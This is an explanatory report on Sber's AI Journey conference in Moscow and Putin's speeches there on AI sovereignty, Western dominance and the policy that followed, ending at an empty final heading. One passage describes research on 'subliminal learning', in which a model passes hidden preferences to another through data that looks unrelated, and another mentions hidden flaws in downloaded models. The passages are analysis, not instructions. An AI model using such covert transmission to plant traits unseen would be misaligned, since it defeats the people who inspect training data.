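# Sber's AI Journey conference and Russia's stated AI policy

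## What is AI Journey, and who runs it?

AI Journey is an annual conference on artificial intelligence (AI) that Sber, Russia's largest bank, holds in Moscow. Its full Russian name translates as "Journey into the World of Artificial Intelligence". Vladimir Putin has taken part every year since 2019 and uses his appearances to set out what Russia wants from AI. The rest of the conference is a mixture of trade fair and scientific meeting, with some school competitions.

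The latest conference ran from 26 to 28 November 2026. On the first day, Putin came to Sber's headquarters on Kutuzovsky Prospekt with the president of Kazakhstan, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. Kolesnikov (2026), who covered the visit for the newspaper Kommersant in *Сбер и молот*, found it much like the year before, including the wait of several hours for anything to start. He wrote drily that the guests were doomed to admire everything. The two presidents spent an hour and a half at the exhibition, where they met a humanoid robot named Green in its new body, heard the Olympic figure skating champion Anna Shcherbakova describe rehearsing with robots on ice, and watched a robot ballet.

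A good part of the Russian government's economic and technology leadership attended the afternoon's speeches at the bank's conference. The audience included Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, a deputy prime minister, the ministers for the economy and for digital development, and the mayor of Moscow. The head of the oil company Gazprom Neft was also there, according to *Путин выступил на конференции Сбера по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), a report from the state-owned news agency PRIME.

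### A bank that builds AI

Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, which grew out of the Soviet Union's state savings banks. The Russian state owns half of it plus one share through the National Wealth Fund, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, chairs its supervisory board. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, was Putin's minister of economic development and trade from 2000 to 2007 and has run Sberbank since November 2007. Gref hosts the AI Journey session at which Putin appears. World Trade Center Moscow's *President of Russia Vladimir PUTIN at AI Journey 2021 in WTC Moscow* (2021) records that he moderated Putin's discussion that year, and he did so again in the years that followed.

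The conference's origins partly explain why a savings bank makes robots. Sberbank had a great deal of data about its customers and wanted to get more out of it. In autumn 2016 it ran a programme called Sberbank Data Science Journey, which Moscow State University (2016) advertised on its website. Contestants received old bank transactions, anonymised and deliberately distorted, and tried to reconstruct the customers' demographic profiles or predict their future spending. The prize fund was 900,000 roubles. Start-ups could enter a parallel contest to propose business uses for the same data.

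Sber's AI products now go well beyond banking, and three terms help in understanding what the speakers say about them. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Sber's family of language models is called GigaChat, and the company unveiled GigaChat 4 at the 2026 conference. A foundation model is a large, costly model trained for general use, on which developers build many applications. Russian speakers call this a "fundamental model", and Putin used the word in 2025 when he said that whole countries were competing for their own, according to the state news agency TASS in *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, with limited human direction.

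In a demonstration at Sber's 2026 exhibition, an AI agent acting for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of reagent on a Sber platform from an agent acting for an Indian company, Pharcos. The price was over 30 million rupees, or roughly $320,000, according to *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, a feature by Chugueva (2026) for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. A demonstration at Sber's own exhibition is weak evidence that companies routinely trade this way.

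### The programme and the AI Alliance

The conference has separate days for society, business and science, and people can attend in person or online. The society day covers education, creative work and daily life, and the business day covers companies and public administration. *Sber plans three-day AI Journey conference in Moscow* (Bacudo, 2026) also lists a forum for BRICS+, the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. *Тренды ИИ-индустрии. Названы новые даты проведения AI Journey 2026* (Osipov, 2026) reported that 2026 was the first year in which anyone who registered could attend the second and third days in person. That offer excluded the first day, when the presidents came.

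Sber also holds smaller sessions around the country during the year. One in St Petersburg in June 2025 drew experts from 15 countries, according to a Sber executive cited in Electronics Media's *Experts from 15 countries discuss future of artificial intelligence* (2025).

Some of this is ordinary scientific activity. Researchers submit papers to a competition, and a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences publishes a selection in a special issue. The second special issue came out in 2023 with a foreword by the organisers, *Вступительное слово команды AI Journey* (2023). Developers compete in the AI Journey Contest, which in 2024 had a prize fund of 8.5 million roubles and four tasks, on generative AI, robotics and systems of cooperating agents. Entrants from 20 countries submitted more than 4,800 solutions, according to the Russian State Library's *International conference on AI and machine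 training “AI Journey* (2024). Schoolchildren have their own track, AI Journey Junior.

The AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies, also supports the conference. Its founders signed the agreement to create it at AI Journey in 2019. Gref said then, in remarks published by Invest in Regions, that members would share knowledge and technology and help carry out the national AI strategy. By December 2024 he was claiming that the alliance had more than 800 member companies, all signatories of a voluntary AI ethics code.

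The Alliance, which includes Sber, also helps run AI Leaders, a national prize for companies, scientists and regional governments. The prize grew out of the conference. ANO Digital Economy and the AI Alliance's *Национальная премия за вклад в развитие технологий искусственного интеллекта «Лидеры ИИ»* traces it to a presidential instruction of 29 January 2023. That instruction appears in the President of the Russian Federation's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта* (2023), a list Putin approved as the follow-up to Sber's 2022 conference.

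### Eleven conferences or eight?

Sources disagree about how old AI Journey is. Vedomosti's *Путин и Токаев прибыли на конференцию AI Journey* (2026) calls the 2026 conference the eleventh, while other accounts date the series from 2019, which would make it the eighth. World Trade Center Moscow (2021) quotes Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, as saying in 2021 that the conference was in its sixth year, and Oreshkin as adding that Putin was attending for the third time. Sber therefore counts from the 2016 data contest, while the shorter count starts with Putin's first appearance in 2019. Later numbering also starts from 2016. Gref spoke of the "ninth conference" in 2024, and TASS's *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow* called the 2025 edition the tenth.

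Attendance is harder to pin down because the figures come from Sber. Indian Defence Industries' *Russian Sberbank hosts AI conference* (2020) relayed the organisers' report, as the 2020 conference opened online, of more than 25,000 registrations from 87 countries, and their claim that it ranked first in the world by number of participants. A year later Sber put the 2020 total at about 30,000 specialists from over 100 countries, with 30 million views of the talks. For recent years it has given numbers of speakers, with over 200 from 19 countries in 2024 and more than 300 from more than 20 countries in 2025. The country counts for 2020 and for recent years aren't comparable, because the 2020 count covers an online audience and the later ones cover only speakers.

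The speakers changed quickly. In 2020 they included researchers from NVIDIA, IBM, Facebook and the University of Oxford, as ITMO News reported. The 2021 programme included a regional president of Microsoft, a vice president of NVIDIA, a research lead from Intel and a managing director of Boston Consulting Group, according to Financial IT's *Artificial Intelligence Journey, Sber’s International AI/DS Conference, Opens* (2021). Intel and the Chinese company Huawei were partners of the event.

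Three months after that conference, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Western governments put sanctions on Sberbank. In November 2022, the main international panel was about AI in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, India and several Central Asian states. Its speakers came from China, South Africa, India, Brazil and Uzbekistan, according to Business Report (2022). The Citizen's *AI Journey 2023* (2023) lists much the same countries for the 2023 conference, plus Malaysia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

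Those two articles are promotional pieces in South African newspapers, so they probably emphasize guests whom South African readers would care about. But Xinhua's list for 2026 is similar, with more than 30 foreign experts from countries such as China, India, Brazil, Serbia, Kenya and Egypt. Sanctions are the most likely explanation, because an American company now takes a legal risk if it deals with Sber, though many Western firms were pulling out of Russia anyway. The break isn't total, since Sber still counted the United States among its speakers' countries in 2025.

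| Year | Dates | Place and format | Putin's part | Notable guests | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | November | Moscow | Speech on 9 November | Founding companies of the AI Alliance | TASS, Invest in Regions |
| 2020 | 3–5 December | Online | Speech on 4 December | NVIDIA, IBM, Facebook, Oxford | Indian Defence Industries, ITMO News |
| 2021 | 10–12 November | Online, opened at the World Trade Center, Moscow | Discussion with Gref as moderator | Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel, Huawei | Financial IT, World Trade Center Moscow |
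| 2022 | 23–24 November | Moscow | Discussion with Gref as moderator | China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Uzbekistan | President of the Russian Federation, Business Report |
| 2023 | 22–24 November | Moscow | Speech on 24 November | China, India, Indonesia, United Arab Emirates | The Citizen |
| 2024 | 11–13 December | Moscow and online | Exhibition, speech, replies to experts | Smart Dubai's founder, head of a Shanghai AI institute | Russian State Library |
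| 2025 | 19–21 November | Sber headquarters | Briefing, exhibition, speech | Speakers from India, China, the United States | TASS, Bacudo |
| 2026 | 26–28 November | Sber headquarters and online | Exhibition and speech, with Tokayev | President Tokayev; experts from China, India, Brazil | Kolesnikov, Chugueva |

### What happens when the president visits

On his visit of 19 November 2025, Putin sat through a 90-minute briefing on AI in Sber's own building before touring the exhibition and giving his speech. According to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025), his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said afterwards that the briefing included a comparison of AI development across the world, information about AI in public administration, and data on the progress of Russia's two main developers of generative AI, Sberbank and the internet company Yandex.

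The 2026 schedule again included a briefing, and Peskov had also announced a meeting with young AI specialists, according to Kommersant's *Путин и Токаев приехали на конференцию Сбербанка по искусственному интеллекту* (2026).

The Kremlin's transcript of the 2024 visit, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), is the best record of how the parts of the conference fit together. Putin toured the stands with Gref and Oreshkin. One stand showed how Sber's language model was sorting questions for the Direct Line, the televised event where Putin answers questions from the public. Putin then gave his speech, and Gref took over as host. Gref picked five of the most common subjects in those questions, including education and healthcare, and invited an expert to speak on each. Putin replied to each expert in turn. At the end, AI associations from BRICS and other countries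 signed a memorandum to create an international alliance.

Putin's remarks drew directly on what he had just seen. He told the audience several times that colleagues had "just" informed him of something, and he praised the Direct Line system as a tool whose results "exceed all expectations". Later he recalled hearing during Sberbank's presentations that AI could save teachers at least 20 percent of their time. Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, confirmed the figure on the spot and attributed it to first experiments with 7,000 teachers. Putin had thus repeated a company's early result about its own field of business within hours of hearing it, and no one but Gref checked it in public.

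Putin has little experience of his own to check such claims against, which probably matters here. The day after the 2025 visit, Peskov said that the president does not use AI in his work (TASS, *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*).

### Organiser and beneficiary

Sber's influence extends beyond the conference. The government set up a subcommittee on AI co-chaired by the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Gref. The Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the subcommittee, also described a plan to fund research, acquire datasets and hardware, and find new ways to regulate AI. Gref was thus helping to steer government support and rules for an industry in which his bank is one of the two leading developers.

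In his 2024 speech, Putin praised Sber's system for the Direct Line. He said that Sber planned to improve it and that it would be "extremely useful" to authorities at all levels. He then asked for digital platforms across public administration, healthcare, industry and transport by 2030. Any Russian AI company could compete for that work, but Sber had the advantage of being the only one with a working system that the president had just recommended.

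Sber does give its rivals room. The bank T-Bank had a stand in 2024, and in 2025 Putin saw Yandex's model Alice AI alongside GigaChat, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions* (2025). Putin has also praised Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS by name. And the state owns most of Sber, so this isn't quite a case of a private firm capturing its regulator. In 2026 Putin wished Sber, a company his own government controls, success at a new stage of AI development, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин пожелал "Сберу" успехов на качественно новом этапе развития ИИ* (2026). State control makes the arrangement easier to understand, but it doesn't give the president an independent source of advice, and it does little for private competitors that want the same contracts.

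## What has Putin argued there about sovereignty and Western dominance?

Putin has told every AI Journey audience that Russia needs to be strong in AI, but his reasons have changed. In 2019 he talked mostly about growth and Russia's rank among nations. By 2026 he was warning that foreign models could change how Russians think. In between, Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions followed and ChatGPT was released. Russian officials now speak of "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose models, data and infrastructure are under national control.

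That phrase covers several worries. Foreign suppliers could cut Russia off, foreign companies could obtain Russian data, and foreign models could influence Russian values. Prestige is also a concern, since a country without its own AI looks less like a great power. Putin tends to treat these concerns as one, though the evidence and the remedy differ for each.

### From growth to sovereignty, 2019–2022

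In 2019 Putin called AI "a question of our future, of Russia's place in the world", TASS reported. He said that healthcare, logistics, space exploration and defence would all depend on it, and that a country that rejected change could see its capacity fall to zero. The next year he recalled companies and even countries that had "slept through" a technological breakthrough, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*. In these remarks he was warning that Russia might move too slowly, not that a foreign enemy threatened it.

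Putin's 2021 speech was largely about economic management. According to CNA (2021), an American research organisation that summarised the Kremlin transcript, he found the government's help for companies unacceptably slow and wanted it to remove barriers to new technology. He also criticised "any attempt to establish a monopoly on data", but he probably meant a Russian monopoly, because he was arguing that the state should open its anonymised databases to researchers and businesses.

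By November 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, sovereignty had become a main theme. Putin said that Russia's place in the world and "our sovereignty, security and soundness" depended on results in AI, though he conceded to the same audience that Russia still had to catch up in some areas (TASS reported both remarks). At this stage, he applied the idea of sovereignty mainly to computing infrastructure. He called for "sovereign cloud technologies", a domestic platform where companies, citizens and officials would store their data and run their applications (Interfax, 2022).

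### Culture enters the argument

By the 2023 conference, a year later, ChatGPT was famous, and Putin focused on the output of AI models. TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin* quotes him as calling dominance by foreign technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible". He complained that some Western search engines and generative models work in a "very selective, biased way" and sometimes ignore or "cancel" Russian culture, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023).

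According to *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), a paraphrase of the speech published by the independent Russian outlet Meduza, Putin described a machine that is given a task and uses only English-language data, so its results leave out Russian science, music and literature as if they didn't exist. He called this a kind of xenophobia and said that other cultures could suffer it too.

Putin also complained that systems trained on Western data reflect the part of Western ethics and public policy "to which we object", AP reported. Adding Russian books to the training data would help with the missing culture, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about ethics, because a model could reproduce Russian literature accurately and still give answers that the Kremlin dislikes.

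In his 2024 speech, Putin turned this into a general theory. According to the Kremlin transcript, he spoke of "worldview sovereignty" because the people who set AI's principles are "guided by certain values" and by their language, history and national interests. He said Russian work on AI should therefore draw on Russian philosophers, religious thinkers and historians, along with mathematicians such as Andrei Kolmogorov. Later in the speech he said that algorithms must be "clear, open, and unbiased", but he didn't explain how a model built on one nation's values could also be unbiased.

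In 2025 Putin went further, arguing that language models produce so much text that they can influence people's worldviews and end up "shaping the semantic space of entire countries". He said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems because this was a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value-based sovereignty". According to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*, he wanted Russian specialists to supervise every stage of training national models, including testing the finished product.

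### Three claims in 2026

Putin gave his bluntest version of the argument so far in his speech of 26 November 2026. He first claimed that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly prompts" those values to millions of people and shapes their "mindset and value code", as translated in Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models, and described this as a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

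Putin also said Russia had to keep up with AI to preserve its identity and prove the advantage of its own values, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). The second aim goes beyond protection to persuading people, which is close to what he accuses foreign models of doing.

His second claim, about supply, was that Russia must never be in a position where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working. He said it would be no less dangerous if outsiders began covertly using a program for their own purposes. He reminded the audience that "our partners simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult situation, as Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) reported.

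Putin's third claim was that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. He supported this by saying that Russian researchers are among the most cited in the field. Few people would deny a country the right to set rules for its own products, and Russia surely has people able to write them. The content of the rules on "behaviour" is a harder issue, because a language model's behaviour includes what it tells people about politics.

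### Has anyone pressed the button?

Putin has a good case on supply. In March 2022 Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations there. The cards are the best example for his side, because those issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country on a domestic payment system that Russia had already built. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, it did not offer the service in Russia.

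Putin said little about why the partners left, telling the audience only that they understood what it was connected with. The companies left after Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments imposed sanctions, so their departure is weak evidence that a foreign supplier would cut off a customer arbitrarily. Still, a country that expects to be under sanctions for years has reason to plan for them, whoever is to blame.

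A bigger difficulty is that a Russian model does little to reduce the country's most important dependency, which is on imports of the advanced chips needed to train and run large models. Bryanski (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, that Western sanctions block these imports and have held back Russian computing capacity.

Charter 97's *Путин обвинил иностранный ИИ в навязывании россиянам «нетрадиционных» ценностей* (2026) reports that Rosneft, a state oil company close to the Kremlin, called it technically unfeasible to require that only domestic companies develop and train models, using Russian datasets, because Russia had not yet built the computing infrastructure and had too little relevant data in Russian. Charter 97 is a Belarusian opposition outlet openly hostile to Putin, but Rosneft is unlikely to side with his critics.

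Using models whose weights are public is also a defence against a foreign shutdown, and it is cheaper than building everything at home. Some developers publish these weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't switch off a copy on a Russian server. Many of the best such models are Chinese.

### Keeping data at home

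Bryanski reported that Putin raised a narrower concern about data in 2025, saying that only Russian models should be used for national security and intelligence work so that data does not leave the country. Putin's position is sensible on this narrow point, because text typed into a foreign model over the internet normally travels to the provider's computers, and few governments would want an intelligence officer's questions to end up there.

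But the argument supports Russian servers more than it supports Russian models. A foreign model with published weights, running inside a Russian ministry, can keep the data in the ministry too. (It could still have hidden flaws, which is a reason to test it carefully.)

Russian control of data doesn't necessarily mean that Russian citizens control it. In 2021 Putin said that the state must take responsibility for storing biometric information, such as face and voice data, while giving banks and other organisations access to it in encrypted form, according to CNA. That arrangement may reassure Russians who worry about foreign companies, but it offers nothing to those who worry about the Russian state.

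### Do models pass on values?

Putin's claim about values is true only if models carry the outlook of the place they come from and users absorb it without noticing. There is some evidence for both.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a broad range of political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted both outright refusals ("hard censorship") and answers that leave out or play down important facts ("soft censorship"), and found censorship in models from all three places. So Putin is right that what a model refuses to say or leaves out depends partly on who made it.

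But they also found that providers mostly tailor the censorship to their domestic audience. If the pattern holds, it weakens the case for the remedy he proposes, because a Russian who switches from a foreign model to a Russian one moves to the provider with the strongest reason to censor what Russians read. The researchers concluded that the public needs a variety of models from different places and more openness about how companies moderate them. Russia's models could add to that variety, but they would reduce it if they replaced all the others.

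In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. This makes Putin's fear look reasonable, but the study covered a single topic, surveyed people immediately and used an assistant built to push a view, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot reshapes a nation's values.

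Putin's own choice of evidence was odder. According to Charter 97, he cited "subliminal" learning, in which one language model passes its traits and preferences to another of similar architecture. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a preference, had it generate data with no visible connection to that preference, and trained a second model on the data. The second model picked up the preference. They did not see the effect when the two models had different base models.

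That experiment is about training one model on another's output, not about people. Russian developers seem to do this kind of training. Charter 97 says that public discussions and leaks have shown Sber and Yandex using Western and Chinese models to train GigaChat and Alice AI. If so, the example is a better warning about Russia's own flagship models than about someone in Moscow using a foreign one, though it would apply only where the Russian model is built on the same base model as the foreign one.

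A defender of Western models might reply that the argument applies equally to models the Russian state approves, and Putin's own premises make this reply hard to reject. He said in 2024 that the people who build AI are guided by their values and national interests, which would also be true of Russian engineers. A model trained on values that officials have chosen will convey those values to millions of users just as quietly. Putin would have to answer that the users already hold these values. That may be true of many Russians, but it can't be true of all of them, and a citizen who disagrees with the government would have more to fear from a domestic model than from a foreign one.

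In the 2026 speech, Putin suggested that smartphone owners should be able to choose which AI model or agent to use, including Russian ones, instead of finding a single foreign app already installed. Charter 97 reads this as a repeat of Russia's earlier rules on pre-installed Russian software. A menu that really included foreign models would be better than a single default, whether foreign or Russian.

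### Prestige, and how far behind Russia is

Putin told the 2023 conference that Russia was one of the few countries with its own generative AI and large language models, and named products from Sber and Yandex (TASS). The claim was fair, but it is little evidence of the models' quality. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* cited a count by Stanford University's AI institute of significant machine learning systems, in which the United States had 16, Britain eight, China three and Russia one.

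GZERO put much of the blame on the Kremlin, which had meddled in private technology firms and deeply distrusted Yandex. The point about Yandex may be out of date, since in 2025 Bryanski named it and Sberbank among Russia's main AI-focused companies. Two other causes have lasted longer, and a Western monopoly doesn't explain either of them. The war led many talented scientists to leave Russia, and sanctions hindered its high-tech imports, according to BusinessWorld's *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* (2023).

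Putin's boasts have become more careful. In 2026 he said that having the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, and that people and AI must also work well together (Sputnik). He may well be right, though this view also suits Russia, which is behind in AI.

### Taking the argument abroad

Russia has made the same argument to other governments, presenting itself as a partner that can help. At the 2024 conference, Putin promised countries of the "Global South and East" advice and technical assistance with AI, and help in building generative models in their own languages (President of Russia). The BRICS alliance launched there joined AI associations and development institutions, so it did not impose the obligations of a treaty between governments.

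In May 2026 Putin announced an international AI alliance that would bring together businesspeople and scientists from several countries, as the state broadcaster RT reported in *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). RT presented it as a new initiative. A second announcement within 18 months suggests that the first alliance had not become what Putin wanted, although he may have meant the two to serve different purposes.

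Kazakhstan is the most interesting test because it is a close partner of Russia with AI plans of its own. At AI Journey in 2026, President Tokayev spoke of Russia's "obvious successes" in AI under the most difficult geopolitical conditions, according to Vesti's *Президент Казахстана выступил на конференции AI Journey 2026 в Москве* (2026). He also said Kazakhstan and Russia would expand cooperation in advanced technology, Vedomosti reported.

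This was warm, but Tokayev is warm to other hosts as well. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that the event was a testament to China's remarkable achievements in AI, according to his office, Akorda, in *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In May a Kazakh research institute spoke about building a "sovereign AI ecosystem" in which the Chinese company Huawei has a complementary role (ISSAI, 2026). Kazakhstan has also proposed its own plan to use AI to support the "four freedoms" of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. The country has two supercomputers and is building a large cluster of data centres, according to 24.kz's *AI and digital economy take center stage at EAEU forum in Astana*.

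Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, tried to sell Russian AI to these neighbours in March. He said Russian products are popular at home because they take account of users' language and culture, and gave Yandex's assistant Alice as an example, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026). But Alice is a foreign model in Kazakhstan, so anyone there who accepts Putin's argument about foreign values has a reason to be wary of it. Kazakhstan's combination of friendship with Russia, Chinese hardware and local models looks like a sensible response.

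At the United Nations, Russian diplomats talk about monopoly and leave out traditional values. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said in July that AI should serve all countries and not "a narrow circle of states and corporations" (Sputnik, *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI*, 2026). In September Russia's UN mission warned that Western states, which it said predominate in the Security Council, might use the Council to impose a selfish approach to AI on everyone else (RAPSI, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, 2026). The warning is exaggerated, since Russia can veto any substantive Council resolution.

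On 24 November 2026, two days before Putin's speech, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The fullest account is *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных* (2026), from the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab. The draft supports two existing UN bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. It also backs training programmes and wider access to computing power. Much of the disagreement was over the sixth paragraph, in which the Assembly would recognise that open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen countries' digital sovereignty. The draft excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service.

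Russia's deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters were countries that don't want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate how they develop digitally. He added that Russia had deliberately kept politics out of the text and that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). China also backed the draft and called for the UN to keep the central role in regulating AI.

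The Western objections were more specific than Chumakov suggested. The American delegation said that the draft favours particular technologies and puts self-reliance above access to a wide range of products and partners. Britain argued that each state should decide which kind of model suits it, without encouragement from the General Assembly to choose a particular one. The European Union, Japan and others worried about reopening or duplicating UN processes that governments had already agreed on, SecurityLab reported.

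Russia has the better argument on open models in this exchange. A poor country that can download a capable model and adapt it has more independence than one that can only rent access, and the draft leaves every state free to rent if it prefers. The draft is also more generous than the idea Putin presents at home, because it lets a country use models that foreigners have trained. But fewer than half of the 178 states that took part voted for it. The full General Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Its resolutions don't bind governments, so adoption would give Russia's partners a statement of principle, and they would still need to obtain chips.

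## What policy followed from the speeches, and how much was carried out?

Putin's speeches at AI Journey turn into policy, usually within a few months. Officials have revised the national AI strategy, set up commissions and issued lists of tasks roughly when he said they would. They have done much worse on aims that need chips, money or people.

### From a speech to a list of tasks

Putin asks the government for something in his speech, and the Kremlin then publishes presidential instructions, a list of tasks with deadlines and responsible officials. The list for the 2025 conference, numbered Pr-22, is dated 3 January 2026. Ministries turn the tasks into decrees, programmes or budget lines, and the responsible officials report back.

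In 2026, slides from the Ministry of Economic Development cited two items of Pr-22 as grounds for the ministry's work with foreign scientists. One concerned the use of a study forecasting AI research, and the other cooperation with individual countries.

Reporting back is probably the weakest step, because the people who carry out a task also tend to judge the result. *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, a report by Russia's science ministry, counted 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024 against a plan of 90. This may be good news for Russian science or a sign that the plan was too easy, but either way it is weak evidence of whether Russia has AI that people want to use.

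### The 2019 strategy and its revision

Putin approved the national AI strategy by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019, a month before his first AI Journey speech. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree required the government to fund the strategy in every budget from 2020 to 2030 and to report to the president each year. It also called for an association to coordinate companies and scientists. The AI Alliance, founded at the conference a month later, fits that description.

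Most of the goals were too vague to test. By 2024 Russia was to have "a significant increase" in scientific articles, citations and practical applications, and "significantly" more specialists. But one goal for 2024 could be tested, which was for Russian microprocessors to be as fast and energy-efficient as their foreign equivalents.

Russia missed it. According to the economy ministry's slides, the country has no chips of its own, supplies are difficult, and the pace of Russian discoveries lags behind the world's as a result. (Russian companies have designed general-purpose processors, so the ministry presumably means chips suited to AI.)

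Putin quickly kept his promise to revise the national AI strategy. On 24 November 2023 he told AI Journey that he would approve a new edition "shortly", according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, 12 weeks later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* records. But the 2019 decree had required an update every three years, so the revision was more than a year overdue.

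The new text defined "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence", among other terms, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. It also set numbers, which was the more useful change. Some of the numbers in the table come from TASS's report of the decree, and the others come from Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko, who described the coming revision in Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*.

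| Measure | 2022 | Aim for 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of services in developing and running AI | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles | TASS |
| University graduates in AI each year | 3,000 | 15,500 | TASS |
| Public trust in AI | 55% | At least 80% | TASS |
| Companies using AI | Not given | 95% | Interfax |
| Organisations with state support and cheaper or easier access to computing power | Not given | About 5,000 | Interfax |

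The trust target is odd because a government can raise trust by making AI more reliable or by advertising it, and the number would look the same either way.

### Eleven trillion roubles

The figure that officials repeat most often is that AI will add 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030. It began as a conditional forecast by Chernyshenko's office, which predicted a total of 11.2 trillion roubles of additional GDP by 2030 "with maximum investments over 5 years", according to *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. By November 2025 Putin was treating it as a goal of the national strategy, without the investment condition.

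It also isn't clear what the number measures. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in February 2024 that the effect would exceed 10 trillion roubles by 2030 and add almost 6 percent to GDP, according to TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024). That percentage makes sense only if the whole sum comes in a single year. Spread over five years, 11.2 trillion roubles is about 2.2 trillion a year, or a little over 1 percent of the same GDP.

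Mishustin added that the effect had already reached 1 trillion roubles, the level Chernyshenko had forecast for 2025. Russian companies may have been well ahead of schedule, but it seems at least as likely that nobody had a reliable way to separate the effect of AI from everything else a company does.

### A task force with powerful members

In 2025, Putin asked for a body that could run AI policy. The government had already set up a centre for AI development in June 2025 under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, according to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025). But Putin said the existing analytical centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He wanted a "headquarters" (Reuters translated this as a task force) that could set tasks and check that people completed them, according to *Establishment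 of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) by the Russian law firm KKMP.

Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reported on 26 February that Putin had created a presidential commission on AI, 14 weeks after he called for such a body. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin are its co-chairs. Its members include the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development, the head of the FSB security service, Sber's Herman Gref and a former Yandex executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan. Putin also told regional leaders to set up their own commissions by 1 June.

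This answers his complaint about power, since few Russian officials can ignore a body that includes the finance minister and the head of the FSB. It is less clear whether it adds independent scrutiny, because Grigorenko holds two other AI posts. He leads a new government subcommittee on AI, which sits below the commission, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*. He is also the curator of the federal AI project, the main spending programme under the strategy. Having one person in charge may speed things up, but it also means he will often be checking his own work.

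The commission's known work so far is mostly coordination. In April 2026 Putin met officials and technology companies at the Kremlin and asked for the "most sovereign" products possible and for links between AI and defence. Agencies were to replace paper reports with public demonstrations of their algorithms, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). A working demonstration is harder to fake than a report, but it can still mislead because the agency chooses what to show.

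In June the State Council's commission on the data economy also took up AI. The Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research organisation whose chairman attended, said this was essentially the first attempt to introduce AI systematically in Russia and assess its real-world impact. If so, the strategy had been running for more than six years before anyone tried to measure its results properly.

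In 2025 Putin also requested full information from ministries on their use of AI, due by March 2026, and a national plan for introducing generative AI across industries and regions. A year later he proposed that Russia approve a "national action plan" for AI. These may be two different documents, but it looks as though the original plan was late or hadn't satisfied him. He had already complained in December 2025 that technology policy was moving too slowly, according to Business Magazine's *Putin: It Is Important to Fine-Tune the System of Management for Technology Policy* (2025).

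### Vedyakhin's nuclear club

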